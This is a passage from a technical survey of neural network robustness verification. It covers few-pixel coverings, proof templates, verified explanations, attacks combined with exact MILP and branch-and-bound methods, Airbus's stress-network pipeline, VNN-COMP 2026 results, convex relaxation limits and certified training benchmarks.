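Calzone and its successor, CoVerD by Shapira and colleagues, use more efficient coverings than rows and blocks. As Das and colleagues describe them, Calzone runs sample proofs to predict a good size for the first sets, then covers any set it can't prove with smaller ones. CoVerD predicts how large the sets would be in several possible coverings, chooses one, and constructs only that covering, generating its sets as needed. Starting with larger sets takes fewer queries but leads to more failures, so the best size depends on the network and the image. If a set of exactly k pixels is still unknown, both tools pass it to a complete verifier.

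Das and colleagues used the two tools to generate queries for k = 3, including some in which 100 or more pixels could change. They compared two approximate methods, without the complete verifier, on up to 75,000 queries for each of ten images. The table gives the share of Calzone's queries that each method proved. PGD training is a form of adversarial training, and certified patch training uses computed bounds to make a network robust to changes in a small patch of the image.

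| Network | Zonotopes (DeepZ) | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 96.5% | 89.7% |
| Digits, PGD training | 92.6% | 86.7% |
| Digits, certified patch training (medium) | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| Colour photographs, ordinary training | 54.3% | 13.0% |
| Colour photographs, PGD training | 58.1% | 14.4% |
| Colour photographs, certified patch training (medium) | 97.6% | 98.9% |

On the ordinarily trained network for colour photographs, at least 41% of all queries were proved with zonotopes but left unknown with intervals. On the networks with certified patch training, intervals proved slightly more queries than zonotopes.

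These are percentages of queries, not of images. An image is proved robust to three-pixel changes only if every set of three pixels lies within at least one proved set, so a single unresolved set of three leaves the whole image unknown. A network could in principle have 96.5% of its queries proved and no image fully proved until the verifier subdivides the remaining queries. Some of the failed queries may also be false as stated, since they allow far more than three pixels to change.

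Das and colleagues dropped networks trained with two other methods, SABR and TAPS, because the approximate verifiers proved far fewer of the few-pixel queries on them. Both methods train a network to be provably robust when every pixel changes slightly, so a high proof rate for small changes to all pixels doesn't guarantee a high proof rate for large changes to a few.

### Reusing proofs between sets

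The queries for one image differ only in which pixels change, so their calculations are often similar after a few layers. A verifier can exploit this with a template, which is a box of neuron values at some layer that it has already proved all lead to the correct label. If a later query's computed limits at that layer fit inside the box, the query is proved too, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Otherwise it continues through them, so a failed match adds time but does not itself produce an unknown answer.

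The verifier builds a template by finding the largest ε it can prove with many pixels changing at once, then widening the resulting box for as long as the proof still holds. Whether this saves time depends on how many queries fit. In a simplified version of the formula that Das and colleagues use,

speed-up = 1 / (1 + overhead − match rate × share of layers skipped)

where the overhead is the cost of making and checking templates, as a share of the normal running time. Suppose a seven-layer network has a template after layer 2, an overhead of 10% and a match rate of 60%. A match skips five of the seven layers, so the speed-up is 1/(1 + 0.1 − 0.6 × 5/7), or about 1.5. With no matches it is 1/1.1, or 0.91, which means that the templates slow the verifier down.

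Many of the failures come from undecided neurons. Changing different pixels can leave different neurons undecided, and a template that covers all of these queries must treat all those neurons as undecided, which may make its bounds too loose for a proof. Das and colleagues measured how many neurons stayed decided across most queries, and found that networks and layers with more such neurons generally had higher match rates. The exceptions were early layers of some colour-photograph networks, where the same neurons stayed decided but their bounds differed too much across queries to fit in one box.

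Earlier work always placed templates after layers 2 and 3. On the large digit network with certified patch training, 87% of Calzone's queries matched a template and zonotope verification ran 1.91 times as fast. On the ordinarily trained network for colour photographs, none matched and the speed fell to 0.90 times the original. FastCert, Das and colleagues' tool, first tries 200 sample queries on each image and uses templates only where it predicts they will save time. It reached 2.10 times the original speed on the first network and 0.99 times on the second. Averaged over all the tasks, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed placement. These gains are small compared with those from covering, which cut 80 million queries to 3,276 in the row example.

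### Verified explanations

A verified explanation is a set of inputs that, if they keep their original values, guarantee the prediction whatever the other inputs do within ε. The verifier finds it by trying to free the inputs one at a time:

1. Start with every input fixed.
2. Let one more input vary, together with those already freed, and ask the verifier for a proof.
3. If it finds a proof, leave that input free. If it finds a counterexample or can't decide, fix the input again.
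4. Continue until every input has had a turn. The inputs still fixed form the explanation.

This is in effect a sweep over k in which the verifier chooses which inputs to perturb. If an explanation keeps 100 of 784 pixels, the verifier has proved local robustness with the other 684 all changing together. Each proof must vary the inputs together because, as *FAME* points out, two inputs that are harmless alone can jointly change the prediction.

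An unknown answer makes the explanation larger than necessary, since the verifier keeps an input it could have freed. For example, the output of the four-input network with ε = 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.6 is stable with all four inputs varying, so the smallest explanation is empty. With intervals, the verifier can prove stability for k = 2 but not k = 3, so it frees two inputs and keeps two. With α-CROWN, it can prove stability for k = 3 but not k = 4, so it keeps one. An engineer who read these explanations literally would conclude that the output depends on two inputs in the first case and one in the second, but the explanations differ only because the bounds do.

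*FAME* reports how much this costs on real networks. It frees as many inputs as the margin allows, based on each input's contribution to the CROWN bound. If the computed margin is 1 and four inputs could reduce it by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the first three can vary together because they total 0.6. Adding the fourth would bring the total to 1.2. CROWN's bounds are tighter when fewer inputs may vary, so *FAME* starts by limiting how many can change at once, frees a group, and recomputes the bounds with that group free. On a convolutional digit classifier with ε = 0.05, the average results were:

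| Method | Pixels kept | Pixels free to vary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, one round | 190 | 594 | 0.5 s |
| CROWN, repeated rounds | 122 | 662 | 5.6 s |
| Repeated rounds, then an exact verifier | 114 | 670 | 33.8 s |

The first improvement came from better use of the same approximate verifier. Before the last step, attacks showed that some of the 122 pixels had to be kept, leaving about 104 undecided. The exact verifier freed only about nine of the pixels CROWN had kept. On a fully connected digit classifier, the exact verifier freed fewer than one on average, so most of the inputs CROWN couldn't free were probably needed.

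Explanation size also depends on the order in which the verifier tries the inputs. VeriX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier throughout, kept 160 pixels on the same convolutional network, while the combined method kept 114. Both methods are designed to find an explanation from which no single pixel can be removed, but there can be many such explanations of different sizes. A larger explanation therefore does not always mean looser bounds.

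De Palma and colleagues built such an explanation through their nine breast-cancer queries, with ε = 0.6. The verifier freed inputs 1 to 5, found a counterexample for input 6, timed out on 7, freed 8 and timed out on 9. The standard explanation contains inputs 6, 7 and 9, but does not show that the verifier found a counterexample only for input 6.

Their alternative keeps a separate list of unknown inputs and lets those inputs vary in later queries. With input 7 varying, the verifier found counterexamples for inputs 8 and 9. The new explanation has four inputs instead of three, but it distinguishes inputs 6, 8 and 9, which have counterexamples, from input 7, which is still unknown. The counterexample for input 8 also shows that input 7 has to stay fixed in the first explanation once input 8 is free, because the prediction can change when inputs 1 to 5, 7 and 8 all vary. Only input 9 might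 be unnecessary there.

Separating out the unknown pixels is more useful on large networks, where timeouts are common. For one digit image and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard explanation at ε = 0.25 covered a large part of the image. When De Palma and colleagues separated out the unknown pixels, the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small area and suggested a recognisable change in the digit. The verifier also freed four more pixels.

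## Resolving unknown answers with attacks and exact methods

Evaluators can settle unknown answers with attacks and with exact methods, which are complete verifiers. The usual order of work is:

1. Attack every test point, since a point with a counterexample needs no proof attempt.
2. Run an approximate verifier on the points where the attack failed. It settles most of the easy proofs quickly.
3. Run an exact method on the remaining points. It is by far the slowest step, so it should receive as few points as possible.

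Several competition tools work this way. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV, for example, first simulates the network on sample inputs, then tries increasingly tight approximations, and uses exact analysis last.

### Gradient attacks

The gradient of an output lists how fast that output changes as each input rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used in the magnitude sweeps, follows it towards a violation. To push output f_i upwards, each round changes every perturbed input j by a small step η:

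x′_j ← clip( x′_j + η · sign(∂f_i/∂x′_j) )

The sign is +1 if raising the input raises the output, −1 if raising it lowers the output, and 0 if it has no effect. The clip function, called the "projection", moves any value outside the range from x_j − ε_j to x_j + ε_j back to the nearest end. The attack stops when the output breaks a limit or after the last round.

On the four-input network, the attack starts at s = 0.5, where the gradient with respect to every input is 1. It raises the inputs until s passes 1, where f is 1 and the gradient is 0, and so finds the true largest deviation, 0.5. At k = 4, α-CROWN's bound on the deviation is 0.625. The tolerance of 0.6 lies between the two, so neither method determines whether the deviation can exceed it.

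Flat regions can also make an attack miss a real violation. Suppose each input is 0.375, so that s = 1.5 and f = 1, and the tolerance is 0.4. With ε = 0.25, the inputs can lower s to 0.5, where f is 0.5, so the property is false. But f is flat around s = 1.5, so an attack that starts at the original input never moves. A random start has a 1 in 24 chance of landing where s is below 1, and from there the gradient leads to the counterexample. Random sampling alone is much less likely to succeed, because a sample is a counterexample only if s is below 0.6, which happens about once in 15,000 tries.

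### Encoding the network exactly

An exact method can express the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an undecided ReLU with incoming value z between l and u, the verifier adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and constrains the output y as follows:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

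If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible y would be u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The exact problem therefore differs from this relaxation only in requiring a to be 0 or 1.

The verifier then adds the negation of the property, for example that at least one output exceeds a limit, and passes everything to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property is true.

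### Branch and bound

Solvers avoid checking every combination of 0s and 1s by using branch and bound, which many neural network verifiers also use directly:

1. Compute bounds for the whole problem, and stop if they prove the property.
2. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron and split the problem into two cases, one where its incoming value is at most 0 and one where it is at least 0. With only a few inputs, splitting the range of an input can work better.
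3. Compute bounds for each case, and close the cases where they prove the property.
4. Split the open cases again, until none remain, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

In the four-input network, the neuron h₂ switches on at s = 1. Splitting it there gives two cases:

- If s ≤ 1, h₂ is 0 and f equals h₁. The incoming value of h₁ is at most 1, so f lies between 0 and 1.
- If s ≥ 1, both neurons are active and f = s − (s − 1) = 1.

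In both cases f stays within 0.5 of its original value, inside the tolerance of 0.6. Neither bound depends on k or ε, so a single split proves the property at every magnitude. The choice of neuron matters. If plain CROWN splits h₁ at s = 0 instead, its upper bound on f at r = 1 is still 1.5 in the case s ≥ 0, so it has to split again.

The first case works only if the verifier uses the assumption s ≤ 1 when it bounds h₁, because the box of inputs still contains points with a larger s. β-CROWN, the source of the β in α-β-CROWN, does this with a multiplier β. When s ≤ 1, 1 − s is never negative, so the verifier can add β(1 − s) to any upper bound and keep it sound for every β ≥ 0. The upper bound on h₁'s incoming value becomes s + β(1 − s). With β = 1, s cancels and the bound is 1.

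This means the verifier doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each case, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains. A GPU can then bound thousands of cases at once.

### Airbus's pipeline

Ducoffe and colleagues combined the three steps to check their stress-prediction networks, each with two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs. Airbus had previously checked stability by random sampling, which was slow and covered only part of each neighbourhood.

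The PGD attack targeted each of the 81 outputs separately, once to raise it and once to lower it, using 20 steps of size 0.01. CROWN then tried to prove stability at the points where the attack had failed. The exact step was a mixed-integer program limited to 300 seconds per point, and no point reached that limit. The team tested 1,000 points and published timings for two networks, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and one for 500.

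| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Unknown after CROWN alone | 446 | 471 |
| – of these, violated | 442 | 448 |
| – of these, stable | 4 | 23 |
| Time for exact method alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| Time for CROWN, then exact | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for attack, then exact | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time for attack, CROWN, then exact | 16.6 s | 320 s |

CROWN verified 99% of the stable points on the first network and 96% on the second. Almost all of its unknown answers were real violations, and the attack found all of these violations.

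The full pipeline was 16 times as fast as the exact method on the first network and 3.4 times as fast on the second. On the 2-epoch network, the attack accounts for nearly all of the speedup. The exact method spent its time there finding counterexamples, at roughly 0.6 seconds each, while the attack went through all 1,000 points in 10.7 seconds. Running CROWN before the exact method saved no time on this network, because the exact method begins with its own bound propagation, which settled all but four of the stable points.

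On the 500-epoch network, CROWN helped more, cutting the time from 580 to 320 seconds. The exact method took 307 of those 320 seconds on the last 23 points, or about 13 seconds per point. A few stable points that are hard to prove can therefore take up most of the evaluation time.

The order of the first two steps matters less. CROWN took 3.3 seconds for all 1,000 points of the 2-epoch network. If the attack takes equally long on every point, running CROWN first would have cut the combined time of these two steps from 12.7 to about 8 seconds. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest trying this order.

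Longer training did not make the network more stable, but it made verification harder. Stability was violated at 44.2% of points after 2 epochs and at 44.8% after 500, while the exact method alone took four times as long to run.

The study covers only small networks and one property, and counterexamples were easy to find. Ducoffe and colleagues expect verification to take longer as they train more stable networks, because attacks will settle fewer points. They also think those networks may require stronger attacks.

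The share of stable points among the unknown answers also varies between networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, report approximate and exact results for a small convolutional digit classifier at ε = 0.1. Of 88 correctly classified images, the zonotope method DeepZ proved 56 robust, and exact verification proved 69. So 13 of the 32 images that DeepZ left unknown were robust, or 41%, compared with 1% and 5% of the unknown points on Airbus's two networks. An evaluator who assumed that nearly all unknown points were unstable would have badly underestimated this classifier's robustness.

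### Why exact verification can take exponential time

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. With all 330 ReLUs of an Airbus network undecided, there would be about 10^99 combinations. Branch and bound usually settles large groups of combinations at once, which is how the exact method could finish in seconds.

There is no known way to guarantee this for every network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

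One way to build such a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, is as follows:

- The example clause becomes ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- The second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.

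Some input between 0 and 1 gives a first output of 1 and a second output of 0 exactly when the clauses can all be true together. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether such an input exists would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method does.

VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems in a similar way, with up to 100 variables. The organisers know the correct answer to each, so they can also use these networks to catch errors in verifiers.

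### What remains unknown at a time limit

When branch and bound runs out of time, some cases remain open. The number of closed cases is a poor guide to the final answer, because the only counterexample may be in the last open case. The run still gives a sound bound, which is the worst limit over all the cases. If a bearing's predicted life is allowed to rise by at most 50 hours and the worst limit is 52, the verifier has proved that the prediction rises by no more than 52 hours, and an engineer can decide whether that is good enough.

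Timeouts can also prevent a comparison between networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α-β-CROWN on six networks trained to be provably robust, with 10,000 images per network and 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. The rates for two networks that classify small colour photographs at ε = 2/255 were:

| Network | Proved | Timed out | Possible range of the true robust share |
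|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The standard network has the higher proof rate, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network could be more robust. The timeouts on the wide network alone took about 400 hours of running time and did not show which network is more robust.

### Results from the verification competition

VNN-COMP is the best public record of how many problems current tools can solve. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α-β-CROWN came first of seven ranked tools on 16 regular benchmarks. The tool's developers had added a method that discards parts of the problem already proved safe and tightens the bounds on the rest, which cut the running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

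α-β-CROWN won again in 2026, on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. It solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations, and left 209 unsolved (6%). The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers created it with the AI coding tool Claude Code in two months.

The table gives α-β-CROWN's 2026 results on seven benchmarks. The last column gives results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack, CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits a problem into cases. A dash means the organisers list no result for SuperSimple.

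| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsolved | SuperSimple: proved / violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 54 / 38 |
| Collins bearing life | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 | – |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 / 6 |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 | – |
| Digits and colour images (CORA) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 21 / 126 |
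| Colour photographs (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 / 33 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 / 11 |

The two aviation benchmarks at the top are now easy for the leading tools. Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Seven tools solved every bearing problem.

Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations (85% as many as α-β-CROWN) but only 544 proofs (27% as many). Attacks thus find most of the known violations, while many of the proofs require splitting. The 27% figure is probably lower than an evaluator would see on an ordinary test set, because SuperSimple took part in only 17 benchmarks and the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can prove.

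The unsolved counts also depend on how the organisers chose the problems and the time limits. The last benchmark in the table is deliberately hard, since 18 of its 60 problems had already timed out at 1,000 seconds. The CORA benchmark allows an average of only 30 seconds per problem.

Tools make mistakes even though a wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns only 10. In 2026, NeuralSAT had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α-β-CROWN had one. The organisers checked each submitted counterexample by running it through a reference copy of the network.

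### Verifying similar inputs together

Evaluators usually verify test points one at a time, although a network often processes similar inputs in much the same way. BaVerLy, the system that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built, verifies small groups of them together:

1. It runs each original input through the network and records which ReLUs are active.
2. It groups inputs with the same label and similar activation patterns. If a neuron is active for one input and inactive for another, it will be undecided for the group, so grouping dissimilar inputs makes the problem harder.
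3. It bounds each neighbourhood separately up to a chosen layer, then verifies the remaining layers for the whole group with one mixed-integer program.
4. If the program has no solution, every neighbourhood in the group is robust. If it has one, BaVerLy verifies the neighbourhood responsible on its own and continues with the others.

The program identifies that neighbourhood using a 0-or-1 variable for each member of the group, exactly one of which must be 1. This also keeps the neighbourhoods separate instead of enclosing them all in one large box. A variant that put a single box around the original inputs proved at most two images robust in ten hours, while BaVerLy decided all 98 images in the same set in 1.4 hours.

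The best group size varies, so BaVerLy learns it during the run from how many proofs per second each size has produced. On sets of 100 images with the same label, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one. The largest gain cut the time from 23.6 hours to 5.75 hours. On mixed sets of 100 images, where fewer inputs are similar, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast.

These comparisons are with MIPVerify, an older exact verifier that BaVerLy extends, so they don't show whether grouping would also speed up a GPU tool such as α-β-CROWN. Airbus's property would also need some adaptation, because its output limits depend on the original prediction and so differ between members of a group.

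### Using several processors

Large networks can also exceed the memory of a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways to spread one verification problem over two GPUs.

The first divides both the weights and the bound calculations between GPUs. On a very wide network with one hidden layer, this cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, this version has to use intervals for some hidden layers, which loosens the bounds. The output bounds changed by up to 5.6 for a four-layer digit network and by up to 792 for a six-layer one. They remained sound, but bounds that loose would leave most properties unknown.

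The second method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. Its bounds are identical to those computed on one GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

That saving disappeared in branch and bound. For one digit network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, but the adjustable slopes for all the cases took up about 1.5 gigabytes, which the method does not divide across GPUs. Peak memory rose from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes per GPU. The method therefore helps an evaluator compute approximate bounds for a network too large for one GPU, but it does not yet help resolve the remaining unknown answers.

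Neither method reduces the number of cases. Each case can be bounded separately, so an evaluator can save time by running different cases on different processors. But if every additional undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, doubling the number of processors makes up for only one more neuron.

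## Reducing unknown answers with tighter bounds and different training

Exact methods settle unknown answers one point at a time, and each point can take exponentially long. Tighter approximate bounds leave fewer points to settle. If engineers can still retrain the network, they can also reduce the number of unknown answers by making it easier to verify.

### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

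CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ and α-CROWN relax each ReLU separately, using only the limits on its own input. The smallest convex region that contains a ReLU between those limits is a triangle, so no method of this kind can prove a tighter bound than the best one that triangles allow.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how good that best bound is by computing it for a range of digit and colour-photograph classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The largest magnitudes they could prove were only slightly higher than those from a much faster method. The smallest magnitudes at which a PGD attack succeeded were 1.5 to 5 times as large. Weak attacks could explain part of that gap, but the triangles also did little to close the gap to exact answers. The paper calls this limit the convex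 relaxation barrier.

The barrier also applies to α-CROWN. It can give tighter bounds than a linear program that takes the limits on hidden neurons as fixed, but not tighter than one that has already tightened those limits as far as the triangle relaxation allows.

### Constraints that link several values

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a small example of what a triangle misses. The larger of two numbers can be written with one ReLU:

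max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU's incoming value, x₁ − x₂, lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle's upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. The triangle allows the ReLU to output 0.5 whenever x₁ = x₂, although the output there is always 0. The ReLU's output can never exceed 1 − x₂, because both inputs are at most 1. Adding this constraint lowers the upper limit to exactly 1.

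The extra constraint involves only one ReLU, but it uses x₂ separately instead of only the difference x₁ − x₂. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a verifier on constraints of this type. The verifier's fast version outperformed the strongest possible method based on triangles.

Multi-neuron constraints link the outputs of several ReLUs. In the four-input network from earlier, f = h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(s) and h₂ = ReLU(s − 1). When all four inputs changed by up to 0.25, the triangles allowed f to reach 1.125, and α-CROWN returned unknown. But h₁ is always at least h₂ and at most h₂ + 1. Adding these two constraints keeps f between 0 and 1, which proves the property for input changes of any size.

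Each of them is a cutting plane: a linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any value the network can produce. A bound-propagation verifier can use cutting planes in the same way that β-CROWN uses a split. Since 1 − h₁ + h₂ is never negative, the verifier can add any positive multiple of it to an upper bound:

f ≤ h₁ − h₂ + β(1 − h₁ + h₂)

With β = 1, both neurons cancel and the bound is 1.

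Branch and bound can supply cutting planes too. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input that makes neuron A active and neuron B inactive. Then any counterexample that makes A active must also make B active. In the exact encoding, where a variable is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this becomes a_A ≤ a_B. The verifier can add this constraint to all the remaining cases.

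The difficulty is choosing which neurons to link. One hidden layer of Airbus's stress-prediction network has 165 ReLUs, which form 13,530 pairs and 735,130 triples. The constraints on a triple must also enclose up to eight combinations of active and inactive neurons. Mao and colleagues describe solving multi-neuron relaxations as significantly more computationally demanding than treating neurons separately. Each cutting plane adds a multiplier that the verifier must optimise.

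### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

A relaxation is exact for a network if the limits it computes equal the network's true lowest and highest outputs. According to a theorem by Baader and colleagues, which Mao and colleagues cite, the triangle relaxation can't be exact for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1, so rewriting the network doesn't help. Among continuous functions made of linear pieces, only those of a single input have networks that the triangle relaxation can bound exactly.

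Treating a whole layer at once is stronger but still incomplete. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the first part of a network outputs two nonnegative numbers, u₁ and u₂. Either their sum is at most 1, or one is 0 and the other is at most 2. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 at all these points. But any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the function is 0. A verifier that encloses each layer's outputs in a convex region therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0.

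Constraints that span several layers can fix this example, but Mao and colleagues proved that the problem returns in deeper networks. If a relaxation can treat only a fixed fraction of the layers jointly, short of all of them, then for any ordinary box of inputs and any error, however large, there is a ReLU network on which its bound is wrong by more than that error. The proof inserts layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two parts of the network are too far apart for any constraint to link them. The theorem also covers tanh and sigmoid networks. It is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that multi-neuron bounds are loose on a typical network.

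They also proved two positive results for the best layer-by-layer relaxation:

- For every ReLU network and every box of inputs, another network gives the same outputs on that box and gets exact bounds. The proof constructs it by clipping the outputs to their true range, so an evaluator would need to know the answer already.
- In branch and bound that continues until its bounds are exact, this relaxation never needs more cases than triangles do in the worst case, and it sometimes needs exponentially fewer. This assumes that the triangle method closes a case only when no undecided neurons remain. A verifier that stops as soon as it proves the property may save less, and each case takes longer to bound.

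Two networks can thus compute the same function but differ in how easily a verifier can bound them. The four-input network can be rewritten as

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(s))

When s lies between −0.5 and 1.5, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1.5. Subtracting it from 1 gives a range of −0.5 to 1, so the outer ReLU and f both lie between 0 and 1. Plain intervals now prove the property that α-CROWN left unknown on the original version.

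### Training on computed bounds

Certified training steers a network towards weights that a verifier can bound tightly. It does this by changing the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a classifier with margins m_j over the other labels, the usual loss is

log(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j))

which is small when every margin is large. Ordinary training computes this at the original input and adversarial training at an input found by an attack. Certified training puts the verifier's lower limits on the margins into the formula. The true worst-case loss lies between the last two:

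loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss on the computed bounds

Suppose there are two labels, an attack reduces the margin to 1, and intervals give a lower bound of −2. The loss is 0.31 at the attacked input and 2.13 when computed from the interval bound. Training can reduce the second loss by raising the true margin or by tightening the bounds. Intervals widen at each layer in proportion to the absolute values of the weights, so smaller weights give tighter bounds. But smaller weights also restrict what the network can learn, which is one reason certified training lowers ordinary accuracy.

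In an untrained network, intervals can be extremely wide. Interval training therefore starts with the ordinary loss and raises ε gradually from 0, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe several newer methods that mix intervals with attacks:

- SABR uses an attack to find a damaging input, then computes intervals over a small box around it, inside the perturbation set.
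- TAPS trains the first part of the network with intervals and the rest with attacks.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. With a weight of 0.01 on the interval loss, the example gives 0.99 × 0.31 + 0.01 × 2.13, or about 0.33.

These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. This doesn't make the proofs unsound, because a separate verifier produces them after training.

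Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains the new network to imitate the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains it to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead. As Melis and colleagues lowered the interval weight from 0.05 to 0.0005, ordinary accuracy rose, while the proof rate rose at first and then dropped sharply.

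These methods were all tested on image classifiers. For a regression network, the loss could instead use an upper bound on how far any output falls outside its permitted range.

### Why a tighter relaxation can train a worse network

Training with intervals, the loosest relaxation, works best in practice, even though CROWN's bounds are usually tighter. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to discontinuities, which make the loss harder to minimise.

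CROWN's slope rule can cause a discontinuity. As in the magnitude sweeps, a tiny shift in a neuron's limits can switch its lower line from slope 1 to slope 0, which makes the neuron's lower bound jump. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which doesn't reflect such jumps. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

Melis and colleagues also cite a finding that interval training tightens a network's interval bounds, whereas training on other relaxations does not. How much training can tighten the bounds therefore matters more than how tight they are at the start.

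This is a problem with optimisation, and better training methods may overcome it. De Palma points to evidence that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and to recent attempts to make such training easier. Mao and colleagues suggest training on multi-neuron relaxations, but have not tested it.

### Results on standard image datasets

Research on certified training reports "certified accuracy", the proof rate when the property requires the correct label. The table gives recent results from complete verifiers. "Retuned" marks older methods for which Kaulen and colleagues searched for better settings. Tiny ImageNet has 200 kinds of object. The last row uses ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

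| Dataset | ε | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Proof rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Intervals, retuned | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Intervals, retuned | 51.0% | 35.4% |
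| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% |

Each method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against the proof rate, so a published pair of numbers reflects only one choice of settings. Kaulen and colleagues looked for the whole Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on both measures. For each method, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials, using fast approximate verifiers during the search and α-β-CROWN on the best results.

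Many published networks turned out to be poorly tuned. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, retuning raised CROWN-IBP's proof rate from a previous best of 57.1% to 60.9%, and the accompanying ordinary accuracy from 67.6% to 76.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP has a proof rate 2.5 points higher than that of the newer AD-CERT, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. At the larger magnitudes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, plain interval training, a method from 2018, comes within half a point of AD-CERT's proof rate.

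Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant, because changing the training seed can produce them. AD-CERT improves on the best earlier published ReLU networks by 0.3 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, so these results don't show that it is a better method.

The figures are also somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the same test images on which they reported results. This is common practice, and they followed it for comparability. When they chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method's Pareto front was worse.

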